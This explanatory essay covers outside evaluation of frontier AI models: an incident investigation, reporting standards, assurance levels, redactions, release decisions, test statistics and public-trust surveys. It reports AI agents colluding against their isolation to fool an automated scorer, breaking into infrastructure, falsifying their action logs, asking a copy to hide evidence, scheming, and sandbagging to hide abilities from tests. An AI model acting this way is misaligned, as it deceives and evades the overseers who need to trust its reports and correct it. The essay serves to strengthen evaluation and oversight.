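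The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents knew this was outside their task. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

These findings come from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether the records were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

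The records were much worse at first. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and shared a much broader set. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report both times. Until the third visit, they thought one important agent's name referred to a stage of a project. If they had published after the first visit, readers would have had no easy way to spot such errors.

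Even with better records, three investigators couldn't read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. Using another company's model on some of the transcripts would have been a useful check.

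The agents had also falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skillful tampering would be harder to detect.

Much of what the public would want to know was out of scope. The investigators didn't examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behavior, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They also didn't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI published a separate account, but the investigators didn't see it beforehand or check its claims.

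OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One noted redaction removed information about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, which might have helped explain the model's behavior.

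Online critics objected that the team was too small, the questions too narrow and the company too powerful. Some said the report wasn't independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse access next time. The investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The criticism of the terms is justified, but it's a poor reason to dismiss the findings. The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, and the company responded to complaints about missing data by providing more.

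A month earlier, METR had set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's summary of that proposal makes it possible to compare the two:

| What METR says a full inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
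| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

The most serious limitation was that the investigators had no access to the model. With access, they could have replaced the impossible tasks with solvable ones, or changed the instructions, and seen whether the agents still joined an attack. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it too. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it prevented the experiments that could best have shown why the model did so. OpenAI could have let the investigators run it on an isolated network under close supervision.

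## Writing the report: what to publish and what to hold back

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident disclosed that they couldn't run the main model, so readers know to treat their account of its motives with caution. Without such details, even an accurate report can mislead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. It had used a format with one right answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every right answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated its format but hadn't explained that an easier one might hide a difference between the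 models.

To judge a result, a reader needs to know which version of the model the evaluator tested and which safeguards were on. The report should state how much time and what level of access the evaluator had, and which prompts, tools and computing budget it used. It should give each score with a margin of error and the number of questions and runs behind it. It should disclose who paid for the evaluation, who chose the evaluator and who could edit the text. It should also list what the evaluator didn't test, and whether that was because of a lack of time or because the developer refused.

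### Three proposals

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting the results of chemical and biological question sets. Under these criteria, a report should include, for example, a sample question, human scores for comparison, whether anyone checked the automatic grader against human graders, and which results would have proved the conclusion wrong. The criteria are specific enough for an outsider to score a report against them. But STREAM doesn't cover uplift studies or attacks on safeguards, and its criteria measure how well a report describes a test, not the quality of the test itself. The checklist also has no item on who paid for the test or who could edit the report.

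Audit cards fill that last gap. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) want reports to cover who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They also want auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. One useful item is a list of changes that would make the result out of date, such as further training. Audit cards include less technical detail about each test than STREAM does.

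*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, is part of a series by the international network of institutes. It applies to every kind of evaluation and gives the most advice on secrecy. It distinguishes three kinds of information: what the public should see, what an evaluator can share with trusted bodies such as other governments, and the detailed findings a developer needs to fix a weakness. However, it has no scoring system, so an evaluator could follow it loosely and still claim to comply. For a biology test, an evaluator could combine STREAM's technical criteria with the audit card's questions about independence, and use the Canadian guidance to decide what to withhold.

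### How well published reports do

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for any one test were 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or a description of the results that would have disproved its conclusions.

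All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they aren't neutral judges of its importance, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores. They picked companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so the typical report was probably worse. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports partly met the criterion, so the companies could easily improve a lot by copying one another.

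Outside evaluators' reports also left out information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, dated from 2023 to early 2025, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for describing what was tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on the last item. METR has since begun to include notes on its independence. None of the 20 reports described what would make its findings out of date.

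A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that missing details are still the norm. It used software to check about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the token limit. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The software may have missed settings that a developer described elsewhere, and the survey covers benchmarks in general, not just tests of dangerous abilities. But these disagreements are common enough that readers should be wary of a score published without its settings.

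### Assurance levels

A complete report can still leave readers unsure how much the work behind it could prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state which of four AI Assurance Levels applies to their audit. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on the company's claims.

| Level | What it requires | What it can still miss | Cost |
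|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions; some company documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals; samples of logs; staff interviews; rerunning some of the company's tests | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
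| 3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring or hardware itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditors had reached only level 1, in early pilots. They expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which fits level 1. METR's work inside Anthropic has some features of level 2, including conversations with staff, but a level 2 auditor must also rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the audited model is the one in use. No evaluator appears to have claimed level 2 by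 December 2026.

The levels would stop a company from using "independently audited" for both a three-week test and a multiyear inspection. But a single level can hide uneven access. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, had some level 2 access but lacked the model access that even a level 1 auditor gets. A report should therefore give the level and list the access the investigators had.

### Withholding information openly

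Evaluators have good reasons to withhold working jailbreaks, answers about weapons, test questions still in use and trade secrets, but not findings that merely embarrass a company. ISED thinks evaluators must hold back a large share of a test to keep it useful, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

An evaluator can usually describe what it withholds. ISED suggests that an evaluator with a secret set of weapons questions explain how specialists created and checked the set, perhaps with an invented example. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the omitted details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. This works only if the body has time to read the material and can disagree publicly.

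METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how an outsider can assess redactions. In the report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR read the full text and asked what kind of information Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had fairly weighed the public's interest, and whether any of the cuts mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

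Anthropic cut five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR accepted all five cuts, with reservations. It thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. It also thought the public safety label should have mentioned operational security. METR's overall approval is more credible because it raised these criticisms.

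Checking redactions doesn't catch information that a company never put in its report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published everything it had shared privately. For example, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR disclosed this in its review. Learning of the problems made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

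An evaluator should also disclose what was cut from its own report. Lucas Sato of METR did this in an online comment about its GPT-5 evaluation. He listed cuts that included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said that none of them had affected the conclusions. Such a list would be better in the report itself, where readers can easily find it.

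### Publishing the criticism along with the correction

Anthropic sent METR its report on Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3. METR then published a review of each version and advised readers to use the first. The second review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had fixed them. One of the dropped issues was that Anthropic hadn't given a testable description of the abilities a model would need for sabotage. A reader who saw only the second review wouldn't know how much METR's criticism had changed the report.

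The first review also shows why an evaluator should judge a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic's main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a survey of 16 employees, which METR thought could easily miss a dangerous new ability. METR said its confidence came partly from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence nobody could have had when deciding whether to release it.

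In May, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A company could truthfully announce that METR agreed with its conclusion without telling readers that METR had found the argument for it inadequate.

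### Classified results

It is harder to check what a government withholds when the test is classified, as in the US government's unpublished framework for cyber testing, because most outside experts aren't allowed to see the withheld material. A government could still describe the general method, such as having AI agents with their safeguards off attack simulated networks. It could also say what harm the test's threshold is meant to prevent, how many models it tested and how many crossed the threshold. If no model had crossed it in two years while scores on public cyber tests had risen sharply, for example, outsiders could then ask why.

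Even an outline like this can reveal more than its author intends, which is a serious argument against publishing it. METR warns its staff that confirming they don't have access to something "reveals information by exclusion". Only a few companies build frontier models, so an announcement that one of three models tested last month had crossed a cyber threshold could help a foreign spy agency decide which company to steal from. If the government usually announces when a model stays below the threshold, people can infer from its silence about another model that the model crossed it. Disclosing a threshold's purpose could also show an enemy which weakness the government fears most.

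The government could remove much of this risk by publishing yearly totals after the models have gone on sale and describing the threshold's purpose broadly, as "attacks on critical infrastructure" instead of naming a type of power station. If it tested very few models, it could combine two years' totals. An outside body with security clearances could confirm the figures, much as STREAM proposes for other sensitive details. There is a strong case for withholding the totals in the weeks before a release, but a much weaker one a year later, when they would be of little use to a thief.

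### Rewriting "the model was found safe"

This sentence leaves out who tested the model, what harm they looked for and how thoroughly they searched. Brundage and colleagues offer a better pattern for level 1, in which the auditor reports that, in three weeks with API access, it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Even that omits the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the search was thorough or brief.

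Suppose an evaluator has tested whether a model will help people make biological weapons. Its claim could read:

> Over ten working days in March, an outside evaluator tested the release version of the model with its public safeguards on. It sent 1,000 different requests in English for help making a biological weapon and found no harmful answers. For requests like these, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below one in 300. The evaluator did not test other languages, attackers who revise their requests after a refusal, or the model without its safeguards. The developer gave free access and could cut confidential material from the report, but cut nothing. The result no longer applies if the developer changes the model or its filters.

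Each phrase depends on a fact that the evaluator should have on file:

| Phrase | Fact that supports it |
|---|---|
| "the release version" | The developer confirmed in writing that it released the tested checkpoint |
| "with its public safeguards on" | The developer listed the active filters, and they matched those in the product |
| "1,000 different English requests" | Two biologists wrote them, and the evaluator sent each one once |
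| "found no harmful answers" | The automatic grader flagged none, though it could have missed some |
| "probably below one in 300" | The rule of three gives 0.3%; the grader caught 45 of 50 planted harmful answers, and 0.3% ÷ 0.9 is about 0.33% |
| "For requests like these" | The requests came from two specialists, not from a sample of real attackers |
| "did not test" | Time ran out for the first two, and the developer refused to provide a version without safeguards |
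| "cut nothing" | The published text matches the evaluator's draft |

The evaluator should add the reasons in the second-to-last row to the full report, because readers can learn something from a developer's refusal that they can't learn from a lack of time. It should also write its own one-sentence summary, since journalists and the developer will want one: "Testers got no harmful answers to 1,000 English requests for help with a biological weapon, but they did not try repeated attacks."

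## What results should change: release decisions and public trust

An accurate, well-reported evaluation makes no difference if nobody acts on it. A developer close to launch has strong reasons to judge a bad result tolerable, so it helps to decide how to respond before anyone knows the results.

### Matching the response to the finding

If testers get past a model's safeguards, the developer can fix the safeguards and let the same testers try again. A dangerous ability is harder to remove because it is part of the model, so when a model scores above a capability threshold, the developer usually strengthens its safeguards. A limited release suits an ability that helps defenders as well as attackers, since trusted users can fix their own systems before everyone else gets access. Delay makes sense when someone has a specific repair or test to finish. If no available safeguard would hold, the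 developer should withhold the model, and a government with the legal power can ban it.

The response should also depend on whether the developer can undo the release. The same uncertain result could justify a limited launch of a closed model, which the developer can withdraw within hours, but rule out publishing a model's weights.

A threshold also needs an agreed response, a deadline and someone to decide whether the model has crossed it. At present, the developer usually decides. When METR wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, it could publish its disagreement but couldn't trigger a response.

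### What outside findings have changed

Outside testing has most clearly led developers to fix flaws in their products. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that an attack by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

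These accounts come from the companies, which have reason to publicize problems they fixed quickly. But the claims are specific, and the testers could have contradicted them.

There is much less evidence that an outside tester has changed a release decision. The closest case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Apollo Research had tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and released a later version. But it also wrote that its own tests of similar early versions had found much the same problems, and that it had since largely dealt with the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have acted differently without Apollo's testing.

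METR's criticism of Anthropic's sabotage report had a clearer effect, because readers can compare the report's two versions. But Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public when the criticism led it to change its argument for the release.

### Decisions based on a company's own tests

Internal testing led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on September 28. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes these findings to OpenAI's own researchers and adds that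 people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Greater autonomy would have made its tendency to exceed instructions more dangerous.

The decision is evidence that a company's own tests can stop a launch even when stopping is expensive, as is Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos from the public. Neither decision is evidence that outside testing works. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra to the same standard as earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released even though METR had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehavior. To check, they would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score at which OpenAI refuses to release a model.

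Outside results can also come too late for the public to use in judging a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Gangwar. AISI's results from its hardest simulated network appeared in December. AISI may have told OpenAI sooner, but customers and legislators had to wait three months.

### Trust that matches the evidence

Companies and governments often say they want testing to build public trust. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued, in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and in later talks, that the goal should be for people to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who aren't, rather than simply to trust more. People who trust a dishonest company are worse off than people who don't. To tell which companies are trustworthy, people need evidence they can use.

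O'Neill also points out that people trust others to do particular things. You might trust a teacher to teach your child to read but not to drive the school bus. Someone could reasonably trust AISI to measure a model's hacking skills and still doubt that the model gives good medical advice, which the hacking test didn't cover.

When a test addresses a single question, we can calculate how much its result should change our beliefs. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous ability. The test catches 70% of the models that have the ability and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the ability and 900 don't. The test clears 30 of the 100 and 855 of the 900. Of the 885 models it clears, 30 have the ability, so a clean result lowers the probability from 10% to about 3.4%.

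Now suppose the test catches only 30% of dangerous models. It clears 70 of the 100 and the same 855 of the others, so about 7.6% of the models it clears are dangerous. Both results could appear under the headline "no dangerous ability found", but the first lowers the chance that a model is dangerous by about two thirds and the second by only a quarter.

The general formula for the chance of danger after a clean result is:

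q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Here q is the chance before the test, s is the share of dangerous models the test catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, which is 5% throughout the table.

| Chance before the test | Dangerous models the test catches | Chance after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 10% | 30% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 50% | 70% | 24% | 93% |
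| 50% | 30% | 42% | 86% |

Two people can therefore accept the same result and still disagree. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of danger should still put it at 24% after a clean result from the better test. Neither person is ignoring the evidence. They disagreed about the danger before the test, so arguing more about the test won't settle their disagreement.

The calculation also helps show whether a test could affect a decision. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. Delay is then better if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%. If the chance is 10% before testing, the developer should wait. A clean result from the better test lowers it to 3.4%, which justifies a release, but a clean result from the weaker test lowers it only to 7.6%, so the developer should still wait. The evaluator could have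 worked out in advance that the weaker test would not change the decision and spent the money on a better one.

A second clean result helps only if the second test can catch what the first one missed. If two tests each catch 70% of models that have an ability, and their mistakes are independent, two clean results lower the chance that a model has it from 10% to about 1.1%. If both tests would miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognize tests and hide the ability, the second result adds almost nothing. A second evaluator should therefore use a different method if possible.

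Evaluators rarely know what share of dangerous models a test would catch. The auditors in AISI's sandbagging game misjudged most of the models, so an estimate of 70% may be too high for a model that hides what it can do.

### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published in September, 74% said they had little or no trust in them, and only 3% had a lot. Americans don't trust the government much either. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,980 adults that October. When asked about the development of data centers, 71% did not trust big tech companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. Yet 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate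 AI.

Independent experts came first when Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Of those surveyed, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies, while 17% trusted none of those listed. Gallup found in 2025 that 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests.

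Support is even higher when a survey doesn't ask people to choose between testers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, in which 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, and 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky system. Verasight's question mentioned no costs, but in the Quinnipiac poll 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

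The surveys disagree about whether people trust the government more than the companies. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 30% of respondents trusted the US government more than Anthropic to determine whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. Verasight reported that the two were in a dispute over the safety of a new model at the time. AI companies did better than the federal government in Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), although both had more critics than supporters. Morning Consult asked about using AI responsibly, which is different from judging someone else's model.

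People may not believe a government tester's results. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found in September that fewer than half of American adults trusted information from government agencies.

The preference for independent experts is also partly a preference for the idea of independence, since most respondents have probably never heard of METR or Apollo Research. The surveys didn't mention that such groups accept free access from the companies or hire the companies' former employees. People who know about those ties can be much less impressed. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that industry skeptics see METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic as disqualifying, and that some people with Washington connections are thinking of founding rival evaluators. A new group might have fewer ties at first, but many of the people with the skills it would need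 have worked at the same few companies.

### What a label does

Experiments on labels can show what changes people's trust, though most concern consumer products, not frontier models. The largest is in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which describes three experiments with fictional AI systems. The third had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some were told that a panel of experts had verified a system and awarded it a label for trustworthy AI, and the others were told that the same system had no label.

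| Measure, on a scale from 1 to 7 | With label | Without label | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 0.81 |
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | 0.66 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | 0.43 |

These are fairly large effects for a logo and a short explanation. They were about the same for a system that screened job applicants as for one that recommended music, although a bad hiring decision would matter far more than a bad music recommendation. In the second experiment, with 232 people, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one. The list described what the label was supposed to cover but included no test results.

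The label also made unlabeled competitors seem less competent. People who had seen a labeled system rated the competence of an unlabeled one at 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. If evaluators can test only a few models, a safe model from a small company could lose customers because nobody had time to test it. But participants read that the unlabeled system had not received the label. Companies seldom advertise that their products lack a label, so the harm may be smaller outside the experiment.

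*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) comes closer to showing whether people notice a label's quality. In the study, 100 German speakers saw imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. They were told what the seven criteria were but not how anyone had measured or combined them, and the lights were assigned to the products at random. Trust still rose steadily from red to green, as did the intention to use the product.

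Participants who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the traffic-light labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. They relied on the labels even though the labels had no stated basis, but they had no way to investigate them and no particular reason to suspect them. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust. People rated unlabeled products about the same as yellow ones, so they treated missing information as a sign of average quality.

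Other studies found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which seals generally didn't change trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), based on interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 in Switzerland, found that labels increased trust and eased worries about privacy, but did less to ease worries about how well the system worked.

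The mixed results may reflect a "trust tipping point", an idea from earlier research described in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025). Labels may help a system that people are suspicious of but add nothing once it seems trustworthy enough. This explanation is plausible, but the issuer could matter just as much. A seal from an unknown tester may do little for a frontier model, while one from a familiar institution could make people trust the model too much.

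None of these findings shows that people can tell a careful audit from a careless one. To find out, researchers could show people two reports with the same conclusion, one based on three days of black-box tests and the other on months of full access. If both raised trust equally, a front-page summary could not replace a rule about how thorough the work must be.

### Does testing lend companies legitimacy they haven't earned?

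Critics of outside testing worry that a company can invite a friendly evaluator, accept a few harmless criticisms and then cite the evaluation to argue against being regulated. The label experiments make this worry more credible, because people responded to a sign of expert approval they couldn't check. Many people are already suspicious of the companies' motives. In Verasight's June survey, 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public.

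METR shares part of the worry. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, it warned against mistaking the test for formal oversight, and it has also had to correct people who took it for an auditor. Such warnings help careful readers, but a company can quote the favorable conclusion without the warning.

The usual reply is that imperfect scrutiny still finds faults. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, AISI found gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it tested, and the Hugging Face investigators reconstructed much of the attack without access to the main model. If evaluators had refused to work without perfect terms, the public would probably know none of this.

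The reply is convincing when an evaluator reports a problem, which others can often check by repeating the attack, but much less so when it reports none. An evaluator with limited access and ties to the company may have found nothing because it lacked the time, the access or the will. The public can therefore benefit from weak outside testing as long as nobody uses a clean result to justify a release or to argue against a law.

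Even a real improvement in a model's behavior can be hard to interpret. OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, and the incidents it shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught the misbehavior, but said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a standard pre-release test can't settle whether a better-behaved model has improved or learned to hide its misbehavior, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

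If evaluators count bad behavior against a model but don't count good behavior in its favor, no test result could persuade them that it behaves well. They can avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would. For example, they could plant misbehaving copies of a model among a company's agents and count how many the company's monitoring catches. If it caught nearly all of them, a drop in reported misbehavior would be much stronger evidence that misbehavior had actually fallen.

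### Reading an evaluation

A journalist should start by asking the developer what result would have stopped the release. If the company can't name one, the story shouldn't present the test as the reason the model was released. When a company delays or changes a model, the journalist should ask whose tests prompted the decision, since "after safety testing" could refer to tests by the company's own staff, a government or both. It also helps to ask the evaluator how often its method finds deliberately planted problems. An evaluator that doesn't know can still be right about a fault it found, but the story should be cautious about its tests that found no problems. If the story calls the evaluator "independent", it should disclose nearby any ties to the company and what the evaluator did to limit their influence.

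Legislators should be wary of a law that requires only "independent testing", because a company could comply with a short test by an evaluator it chose. The law should specify how thorough the test must be and what happens after a bad result, including who decides and how soon. If it requires two evaluators, they should use different methods. It should also protect the publication of unfavorable findings. Before citing a clean result as a reason not to regulate an industry, legislators should ask how likely danger was before the test and how much the result lowered that likelihood.

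Most frontier evaluations don't measure what matters to someone choosing a chatbot. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons may still give bad advice about medication, and one that performs badly on hacking tests may be good at summarizing a contract. Users should look for a test of their intended task on the product they will use, and try a few questions whose answers they already know. If nobody has tested a product, they should treat its safety as unknown rather than average.
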